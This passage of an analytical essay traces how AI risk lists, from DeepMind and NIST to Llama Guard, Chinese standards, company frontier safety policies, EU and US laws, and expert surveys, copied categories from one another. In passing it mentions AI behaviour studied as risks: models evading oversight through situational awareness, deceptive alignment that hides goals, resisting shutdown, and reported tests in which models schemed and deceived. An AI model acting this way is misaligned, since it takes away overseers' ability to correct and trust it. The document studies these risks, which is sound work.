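NIST did more than repeat DeepMind's headings, but the evidence it cited did not always support including a risk. It kept biological weapons as a heading even though it reported research in which language models gave little help beyond what a search engine could provide. The executive order's priorities explain that decision better than the findings available at the time.

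NIST wrote in its profile that training a single language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. Weidinger and colleagues had compared the emissions from training DeepMind's model Gopher with about 300 passenger round trips between London and New York, starting from Gopher's 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The shared number isn't evidence of copying, because the routes and calculations differ.

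NIST's figure almost certainly comes from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues, which is in its bibliography. They estimated that one project emitted 626,155 pounds, about 316 times the 1,984 pounds for one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco. But the project was an automated search for a better model design, which involved far more computing than a single training run. The paper estimated 192 pounds for one training run of a comparable model, about a tenth of the flight's emissions. NIST is therefore wrong about what the researchers measured, although training a much larger model such as GPT-3 does produce emissions on the scale NIST describes. A later list that repeats both the route and the mistake probably got them from NIST or another summary of the 2019 paper.

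### MLCommons and Llama Guard

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, and Meta, which makes the Llama models, publish lists for the narrower purpose of classifying what a chatbot says so that software can test or block it. Their categories are closer to criminal law and the rules of social media companies than to DeepMind's six areas.

Meta published first. In December 2023 it released Llama Guard, a model that checks whether a prompt or a reply is unsafe, with six categories:

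- violence and hate
- sexual content
- guns and illegal weapons
- regulated or controlled substances
- suicide and self-harm
- criminal planning

In April 2024 MLCommons published a trial version of its safety benchmark, with 13 hazard categories and tests for seven of them. The benchmark used Meta's Llama Guard to grade the answers but did not adopt Meta's list of categories. Only the headings for sexual content and for suicide and self-harm closely match, so the two lists share 2 of 17 distinct headings (12%).

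Two days later, Meta released Llama Guard 2. Its 11 categories all came from the MLCommons list, as Meta acknowledged. Meta left out elections and defamation because a model would need up-to-date facts to judge them. Llama Guard 3 included both and added one category of its own, the abuse of tools that run code.

| Version of Llama Guard | Date | Headings shared with the MLCommons trial list |
|---|---|---|
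| Llama Guard | December 2023 | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | 13 of 14 (93%) |

Meta replaced its own categories with those of MLCommons. The two-day gap between the two publications suggests that Meta, which took part in the MLCommons working group, had seen the categories before they were published. The change let developers compare a filter and a benchmark under the same headings, but it added no evidence that the 13 hazards were the right ones.

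MLCommons removed the elections category from the first full edition of its benchmark, which was released in December 2024 and has 12 categories. Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, still has that category. This difference would reveal Meta's source, an earlier MLCommons list, even if Meta had not named it. Textual critics use the same kind of evidence to work out which version of a manuscript a scribe copied.

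### China's content rules

China's lists are a better test of agreement because some of their categories are older than language models. In 2000, China's State Council banned nine kinds of content from internet services, including subversion of state power, ethnic hatred, rumours that disrupt social order, and obscenity. The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and the generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023 contain similar lists.

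TC260, the Chinese standards committee, turned these rules into a checklist in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). It has 31 risks in five groups. The groups match the five clauses of Article 4 of the 2023 rules, in the same order:

| Group in TC260's requirements | Clause of Article 4 | Closest DeepMind area |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 1 | Toxicity and misinformation, in part |
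| Discriminatory content | 2 | Discrimination |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 3 | Creative economies, in part |
| Violations of other people's rights, including privacy | 4 | Information hazards |
| Inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services | 5 | Misinformation harms |

The dangers themselves don't require this order, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The last group's phrases about accuracy, reliability and types of service also closely follow the fifth clause. Lineage and wording both suggest that Chinese law was the source, and there is no sign of DeepMind's order or phrasing.

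The law's testing rules also give more weight to the first two groups, requiring companies to have at least 50 test questions for each risk in those groups but only 20 for each of the others. DeepMind's list has no equivalent to the political content in the first group.

The overlap on discrimination, privacy and false information is therefore stronger evidence than the overlap between DeepMind and MIT, where one list came from the other. But it is still only partly independent, since China's 2021 privacy law, for example, resembles the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation in many respects. The agreement is also mainly about what people consider wrong. Lawmakers can ban discrimination without any evidence of how often AI systems discriminate, so the overlap is weak evidence of how common the harm is.

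TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in September 2024, has a broader scope. It combines the content rules with technical problems such as poor robustness, data poisoning and attacks that alter a model's input, for which it uses the vocabulary of international research. The second edition, from September 2025, added a third main group for knock-on effects on society and the environment. It gave separate headings to several topics, including:

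- changes in employment
- pressure on supplies of electricity, land and water
- addiction to systems that interact like people
- loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons

The topics suggest some outside influence, because DeepMind's 2021 list already covered the first three, but the wording suggests Chinese sources. DeepMind wrote about unsafe reliance on human-like systems, whereas TC260 used a Chinese term for addiction that also appears in the 2023 rules, which require companies to protect children from it. DeepMind treated energy use mainly as a cause of environmental damage, while TC260 treated it as a matter of balancing supply and demand.

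TC260's heading on weapons is the clearest case. It has missiles in place of the radiological weapons in CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and its four types match those in China's own export controls. TC260 may have learned from foreign lists that AI could spread knowledge of weapons, but it described the danger in the terms of Chinese policy.

At least one Chinese list has a different origin. A framework published in 2025 by the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, lists four types of risk: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added the framework to the collection that December. The framework's headings are much closer to those of Western safety researchers than to Article 4, so its agreement with Western lists is weaker evidence of independent judgement than TC260's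 agreement on discrimination.

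## How the list of extreme dangers spread

Lists of extreme dangers are much shorter than lists of social harm. The lists AI companies publish mostly combine four headings: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better ones. All four appear in some form in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 21 people from Google DeepMind and eleven other organisations.

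### Nine dangerous capabilities

The paper recommended that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and gave nine examples:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, such as a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested
- self-proliferation

Shevlane and colleagues counted a risk as extreme if it could cause, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe disruption to society and politics. No AI model had caused such harm, so they reasoned about which capabilities a model would need to cause it. Most of the nine capabilities they listed would help someone attack or influence other people. A few, such as situational awareness, would help a misaligned model evade human oversight.

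The paper also covers only dangers that call for new tests of models. It leaves out structural risks because they depend so heavily on factors outside a model that testing the model reveals less about them. The omission was deliberate, since Allan Dafoe, one of the paper's authors, had co-written the 2019 paper that added structural risk to the categories of misuse and accidents. Anyone who borrows the nine headings without that explanation could mistake a list of testable dangers for a list of the worst ones.

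Slattery and colleagues borrowed eight of the nine items for the MIT taxonomy's subdomain on dangerous capabilities, omitting only long-horizon planning. Without planning, five of the other eight are in the same positions on both lists, including the last three. The lists also share distinctive phrases, particularly "political strategy" and "self-proliferation". The 2023 paper considered how these capabilities lead to harm through misuse and misalignment, and the MIT description adds failures of the AI system. Despite this addition, a document that copies the 2023 list will fit the MIT subdomain almost perfectly, which is the same circularity that DeepMind's six areas of social harm created.

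### The first three company policies

Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at the companies that published the first three frontier safety policies: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company promises stronger protections. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023.

Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023. It had a general threshold for catastrophic misuse and another for autonomous replication, which is close to self-proliferation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company reduced the second threshold in October 2024 to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. Anthropic said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now thought that replication at that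 level did not require stronger protections.

Few organisations admit that a category began partly as a placeholder. A company that copied the category in 2023, assuming Anthropic had strong evidence for it, would have given it too much weight. The same revision added a threshold for AI research, because automated research could produce advances faster than Anthropic could evaluate them.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The second version, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved autonomous replication and nuclear and radiological threats to a list of topics for research.

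Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. The second version (Google DeepMind, 2025) dropped autonomy as a separate heading and added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developers' goals.

All three companies demoted or dropped autonomy or replication between October 2024 and April 2025. They may have reached the same conclusion from similar tests, or the other two may have followed Anthropic, which had published its reasons. They almost certainly read one another's policies. A footnote in the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) links to the policy pages of METR, Anthropic and OpenAI as part of the discussion that informed the framework.

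The next table compares the nine capabilities with the three companies' voluntary policies as of autumn 2026. "Partly" means that a company covers the capability under a broader heading, at a lower level of concern, or only as a research topic.

| Capability in the 2023 paper | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | – | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | Partly | Partly | Partly |
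| Persuasion and manipulation | – | – | Yes |
| Political strategy | – | – | – |
| Weapons acquisition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-horizon planning | Partly | Partly | – |
| AI development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Situational awareness | – | – | Partly |
| Self-proliferation | – | Partly | – |

Only weapons and AI development are full categories in all three policies, and political strategy is in none of them. The companies probably started from the same ideas but chose different ones to keep, which is better evidence of judgement than if they had kept all nine.

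### The Seoul commitments and METR's comparison

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, but the commitments did not specify which risks, so the text can't explain why so many companies chose the same headings. But it set a deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, at a time when companies had only a few existing policies to learn from. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) notes that company frameworks increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology and application.

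METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve company policies that METR had found by December 2025. Its summary of the threats in each policy gives these totals:

| Danger | Policies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or other CBRN weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 10 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomy | 5 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 2 |
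| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |

The agreement is strong on weapons and cyberattacks and much weaker on the other dangers. METR includes automated AI research among the three most common threats, but only half of the policies cover it. Only three companies, Google DeepMind, Magic and Microsoft, cover all four of the main dangers, even counting autonomy as loss of control.

Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, is the only company without a weapons category. Its policy covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Counting its malware entry would raise the total for cyberattacks to 11. Cohere made the same kind of commitment as the others and still wrote a very different list, so the Seoul process left room for companies to disagree.

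The details also vary under the most common heading. Companies generally ask how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. They also describe the person receiving help differently. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, refers to someone with only introductory experience of biology. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the phrase "basic technical background" or a close variant, which may be a sign of borrowing.

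Besides comparing policies, METR offers example frameworks for companies to consult on its page *Published company policies*, although it says these are illustrations and not recommendations. One of them (METR, 2025) uses the European Union's four main categories: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that start from this example will match the EU and each other, even if nobody at those companies has examined the risks.

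### How law fixed the list

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess those same four risks and look for others. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six risks. The drafters later removed large-scale discrimination from the required list and made automated AI research one of the possible causes of loss of control.

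Recital 110 of the Act, part of its explanatory introduction, says that "international approaches" had identified the need to pay attention to CBRN risks, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control and self-replicating models. European lawmakers were therefore drawing on the existing discussion of AI safety. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, also helped lead the drafting of the Code.

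California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) summarises these as CBRN attacks, autonomous crime such as cyberattacks, and loss of control. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The law's cyber category covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, while most company policies also cover a person who uses a model to plan or improve an attack.

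New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered CBRN weapons and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human involvement, and set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The similarity between the two laws is therefore largely not the result of independent decisions.

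The table follows the categories from 2023 to the versions in use in late 2026. "Loss of control" includes misalignment and autonomous replication. "Partly" means the document covers a danger under another heading, only in certain forms, or without a full threshold.

| Date | Document | Weapons | Cyber | Loss of control | AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
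| Sept 2023 | Anthropic policy 1.0 | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework, trial version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind framework 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | – | – | – | – | – |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic policy 2.0 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | – |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind framework 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
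| April 2025 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Sept 2025 | Google DeepMind framework 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sept 2025 | California SB 53 | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| Dec 2025 | New York RAISE Act, with agreed amendments | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind framework 3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
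| May 2026 | OpenAI legal compliance framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| July 2026 | Anthropic policy 3.4 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2, still in use | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – |

OpenAI's 2025 framework may not last much longer. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising it. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used it to classify its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model was the first to reach the framework's highest level for cybersecurity.

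Loss of control was a full category in the first three company policies in the table, was only partly covered in 2024 and early 2025, and became a full category again after the EU Code. Law may be one reason for its return. When Google DeepMind expanded its coverage in September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down" the models' operations. The Code had used the same three verbs in the same order two months earlier.

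New findings may also explain the category's return. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) linked the change to tests in which recent models had schemed and deceived. Google DeepMind could have been responding to those tests while borrowing the Code's language, so the shared wording does not establish the reason.

### Agreement before and after a legal duty

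A company's choice to list a risk can be evidence that the risk is serious, but once a law requires the listing, the company has to include the risk whatever its own view. In the earlier Bayesian example, three independent lists multiply the odds that a risk is serious by about 19, and ten more independent lists would multiply them by about another 18,000. If a law requires those ten lists to include the risk, they leave the odds unchanged.

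The lawmakers' decision could count as one more piece of evidence at most, and as less if they took the category from the companies. They seem to have done so in part. In announcing its framework for complying with SB 53, Anthropic said that the law made mandatory the kinds of transparency that it and other labs had already adopted. A category can therefore pass from companies into law and back to companies, and its return to the companies adds no evidence.

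Most of the twelve policies in METR's comparison date from before July 2025, so its totals mainly measure agreement before the legal duties applied. Companies could read and comment on drafts of the Code from November 2024, however, so the drafts may have influenced some of these policies.

Since then, some companies have written separate documents for their legal duties, which makes the effect of law easier to see. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers the EU's four risks, and its definition of CBRN risk is nearly identical to the Code's. Its description of loss of control also follows the Code closely, but shortens the list of possible causes and includes self-improvement twice. The Code lists self-improvement near the middle and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models at the end, so the repetition probably comes from condensing these two items.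 The framework also takes its examples of crimes a model might commit (murder, assault, extortion and theft) from SB 53.

A company can copy headings and still make its own judgements. OpenAI and Anthropic both focus on fewer kinds of weapon than the law does. OpenAI includes all four kinds of CBRN weapon, as the Code does, but says that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. Its reasons are that nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside classified settings. Anthropic made a similar choice in its voluntary policy, which by July 2026 had thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

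Automated AI research is the clearest case of agreement that law doesn't explain. None of the three laws and codes has a separate heading for it, but all three companies keep it in their voluntary policies. Their thresholds are similar. Google DeepMind's is met when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's is met when models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost, or when AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and says it has been difficult to define. It would have little reason to keep working on the definition if it only wanted a familiar heading.

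Anthropic's own documents show how much a list depends on its purpose:

| Danger | Compliance framework, Dec 2025 | Proposal for new laws, June 2026 | Voluntary policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | – |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | – | Yes | Yes |

The middle column comes from Anthropic's (2026) proposal on developers' duties, as summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The three lists share only two of four dangers, although one company wrote them all within about seven months. The cyber category is missing even though Anthropic considers cyberattacks important. In the June proposal, the company pointed to thousands of serious software flaws that its Mythos Preview model had found. Anthropic says it wants to keep the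 voluntary policy focused on its highest-priority catastrophic risks and deal with other legal requirements in separate documents.

The voluntary policies may also influence one another more than the law influences them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, predicted that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy would affect what other companies did, and worried that some would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. So even where the policies agree on things the law doesn't require, they may not have been written independently.

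### The dispute over manipulation

Persuasion and manipulation are the best test of whether these organisations judge risks independently, because the same danger has been added, removed and restored within three years. OpenAI tracked persuasion from December 2023. Under its old rules, it said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, so a high persuasion score could have blocked a release.

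In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework. Under its five new criteria, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion instead through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It did not say in the announcement which criterion persuasion failed, but the last is the most likely, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can respond to it.

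Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the revised framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. Removing a category that could block releases was also convenient for OpenAI, though that does not make its criteria wrong.

Three months later, the EU made the opposite decision and included harmful manipulation in the Code, defined as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It did so because the AI Act's recitals list harm to democratic processes and the spread of disinformation among the risks of the most capable models. A law that protects fundamental rights has grounds to cover such harm even if it's gradual and kills nobody. SB 53 has no manipulation category, and its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion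 in damage from a single incident would exclude most influence campaigns.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of extreme dangers in September 2025. Flynn and colleagues said the decision built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. They did not mention the Code, which Google had agreed to sign that summer. The two influences are hard to separate because Google has only one framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate compliance documents and Google apparently has not.

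The company has continued to study the subject. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described an experiment that randomly assigned people to explicit steering by AI, non-explicit steering, or a comparison group without AI, then measured changes in their attitudes and behaviour. If results from such experiments lead Google to change or remove the threshold, that would be good evidence that research, and not only law, determines what is on its list.

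Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached different decisions for similar reasons. In its current framework, Google DeepMind recommends against very expensive security for models that could manipulate people, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself in other ways. Much the same considerations would lead OpenAI to exclude persuasion under its five criteria. Google treats them as reasons for a milder response, while OpenAI seems to treat them as reasons to use a different policy. Their disagreement is mostly about what belongs in a frontier safety policy, so it is little evidence of how dangerous manipulation is.

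OpenAI brought manipulation back into its published frameworks in May 2026, in the document it wrote to comply with EU and California rules. In that document, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks but says its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. It also says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which is consistent with its position in 2025.

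In its caveat to this entry, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says the risk tier is "subject to further research and may be substantially changed over time." Google DeepMind's framework, published six weeks earlier, uses the same adjective and the same eleven words for its own manipulation threshold. Either OpenAI adapted Google's text or both companies worked from a common draft. OpenAI had used its own judgement in removing the category, but it restored the heading because of the law and probably took some of the explanation from Google.

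## Shared authors and expert panels

Two organisations can publish separate lists that depend on the same few people. Studies of co-authorship give some idea of how often this happens in AI research.

### Safety and ethics researchers

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined safety researchers, who study problems such as deceptive or uncontrollable systems, and ethics researchers, who study present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to remove papers on other subjects, which left 6,442. Two human reviewers checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

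Each paper's score is the number of safety terms it matches divided by its total number of matches. A paper that matches "reward hacking" and "red teaming" but no ethics term scores 1 and counts as pure safety. One that matches only "racial bias" scores 0 and counts as pure ethics. A paper with all three terms scores 0.67 and counts as mixed. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and 9% mixed. An author's label comes from the combined scores of their papers. The terms are a rough guide, since "testing" and "validation" are on the safety list but could appear in a paper on almost anything.

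Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. If the sides were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

Roytburg and Miller describe these as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or ethics, but that can't be right. Under their labels, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not have written a paper together, because it would have to contain only safety terms and also only ethics terms. The 16.9% of collaborations that cross between safety and ethics must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation seems to have assigned to one side. Mixed authors make up 51% of authors with two or more papers, so the communities are less separate than the headline figure suggests.

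The method also raises the 83.1% figure. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, which makes them more likely to be placed on the same side. The study's significance test shuffled the labels among authors, which removes this link, so the test can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from it.

The other well-known result is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities. The conference proceedings abstract of Roytburg and Miller (2026) still has this wording, but the detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains that link the two sides. When the labels are shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. A few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together, so this result is weak evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

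The share of author pairs within five steps of each other is a better measure of the gap. For pairs of one safety and one ethics author, it is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random, so the gap is real but modest. Two ethics authors are even less likely to be that close (15.0%).

Given these results, agreement between two safety lists is fairly weak evidence, because the people who wrote them may have worked together, read the same papers and made the same mistakes. A heading that appears on both a safety list and an ethics list has better support, because those lists are less likely to share mistakes. If, for illustration, errors correlated at 0.5 within a community and 0.1 between the two communities, the formula for the effective number of sources would count two lists from one community as 1.3 independent lists, and one from each as 1.8.

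Lists from the two traditions can agree because the same people worked on them. Iason Gabriel and Will Hawkins co-wrote both DeepMind's 2021 list of social harms and the 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. Both lists include help with cyberattacks, but they are not independent because they share authors.

### Inside AI safety

*What holds AI safety together?* (2026), a forum post by social science PhD students at Columbia University, is a smaller study of the safety community alone. It draws on 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Chains of co-authorship connect more than 95% of the authors to one another.

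Fewer than 10% of the authors had different affiliations on different papers. This group makes up over 60% of the authors who most often lie on the shortest chains between other people. Most of them changed employers mid-career, often between universities and companies, and could have carried professional standards with them.

Institutions also showed almost no preference for working with others of the same type. They scored 0.087 on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means that universities work only with universities and companies only with companies. Lists from a company, a university and a non-profit can therefore look like three separate sources when their authors have worked together for years. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced the most papers, were partial exceptions because they collaborated less with outsiders.

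The main weakness is the choice of papers. The students began with landmark papers and added others by following social media and specialist forums and searching for work by prominent researchers. They then checked the collection against four reading lists, one of them from a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who also wrote one of the best-known lists of catastrophic risks. Choosing papers this way tends to make prominent people look central. It may also exaggerate how connected the field is, because it is most likely to miss obscure authors with no ties to the main group.

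Readers of the post raised similar objections. One pointed out that a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as were in the whole sample. Such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which might make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that a larger and less selective sample would be an important check.

### The International AI Safety Report

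Neither study shows whether the same people worked on the risk lists themselves. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, is one place to look. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with eight headings under these categories.

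More than 100 experts contributed to the report, in very different roles. A team of 34, including Yoshua Bengio as chair, wrote the text. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Senior advisers, civil society groups, 18 companies and an international panel then commented on a combined draft. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of the panel. The writers decided which comments to accept, and the panel gave only technical feedback. The report therefore does not represent 100 separate judgements that its eight headings are the right ones.

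The second edition also has a narrower scope, concentrating on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues made this change after consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. They did not conclude that the omitted risks were minor, but a reader who compares only the two editions' headings could wrongly infer that the evidence had changed.

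Roytburg and Miller complain that international safety reports largely neglect bias and fairness. They cite the 2025 edition, but the complaint fits the 2026 edition better.

### The same names on different documents

A small group also led work on the European Union's Code of Practice. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) names 13 chairs and vice-chairs in four working groups, and explains that the selection took account of expertise, independence, geography and gender. The table compares these names with the author lists of the 2023 paper on dangerous capabilities and the MIT repository's 2024 preprint, and with the contributors to both editions of the Safety Report. It includes everyone who appears in at least two columns.

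| Person | Shevlane and colleagues | MIT repository | EU Code | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Author | – | Chair, group 3 | Chair, both editions |
| Markus Anderljung | Author | – | Vice-chair, group 4 | Reviewer, 2026 |
| Ben Garfinkel | Author | – | – | Author, 2025; reviewer, 2026 |
| Allan Dafoe | Author | – | – | Reviewer, 2026 |
| Jess Whittlestone | Author | – | – | Reviewer, 2026 |
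| Daniel Privitera | – | – | Vice-chair, group 3 | Author, 2025; adviser, 2026 |
| Rishi Bommasani | – | – | Vice-chair, group 1 | Author, both editions |
| Marietje Schaake | – | – | Chair, group 4 | Author, 2025; adviser, 2026 |
| Nuria Oliver | – | – | Co-chair, group 1 | Author, 2025 |
| Stephen Casper | – | Author | – | Author, both editions |

Six of the Code's 13 leaders (46%) and five of the 2023 paper's 21 authors (24%) also wrote, advised on or reviewed the Safety Report. Of the 32 people who led the Code or wrote the 2023 paper, two did both (6%). The MIT repository shares only one person with the others.

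The large overlap in people between the Code and the Safety Report probably exaggerates their influence on the Code's list of risks. Group 2 was responsible for identifying and assessing risks, and none of the six shared people belonged to it. Bommasani and Oliver worked on transparency and copyright, and the other four worked on ways to reduce risks. However, the groups worked closely together, and all 13 leaders presented the first draft jointly. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine leaders on its title page, including the four who worked on reducing risks.

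Many other people could also influence the Code. The leaders had received nearly 430 submissions by the first draft, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts the final number of stakeholders at more than 1,000.

NIST's generative AI profile and OWASP's lists are missing from the table because their groups were so large that either could include people who worked on the other documents. At least one NIST author, Reva Schwartz, also worked on the MIT survey of experts described below.

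The sample is also hand-picked. All these documents are prominent, and two were already known to share authors, so the percentages can't be applied to risk lists in general. A fair estimate would require comparing author lists for all 74 documents in the MIT repository, pair by pair. Even then, a shared name would show only that a person could have carried a category from one document to another. Reviewers, for example, may have asked for changes that the writers rejected.

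### A survey of 272 experts

Organisations can also ask a large panel to judge the risks. The biggest recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which used the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then change their own.

The team recruited people in four ways:

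- invitations to conference attendees, authors and people whom colleagues had recommended
- nominations by experts who had already joined
- a public form on which people could nominate themselves
- professional networks

The first two routes produced 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys, so about 40% of the 272 experts must have come through the other two, which included self-nomination. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. They came from 37 countries, but of the 211 who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe and only two were in Africa.

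The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. For each of 24 risks, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a worldwide loss of privacy. Experts did this once assuming that current practices continue, and again assuming that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

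Assuming current practices continue, the average estimated probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). Assuming practical efforts to reduce the risks, both estimates fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

These numbers don't mean that 272 people agreed on 18 catastrophes, because experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise. The number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Averages also hide disagreement, since an average of 10% could mean that everyone answered 10%, or that one person in five answered 50% and the rest answered zero. Saeri and colleagues did not apply their consensus test to these answers, and they report that experts differed sharply on the chance of catastrophe. Some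 averages are also too uncertain to place firmly above 10%. For false information, the average was 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

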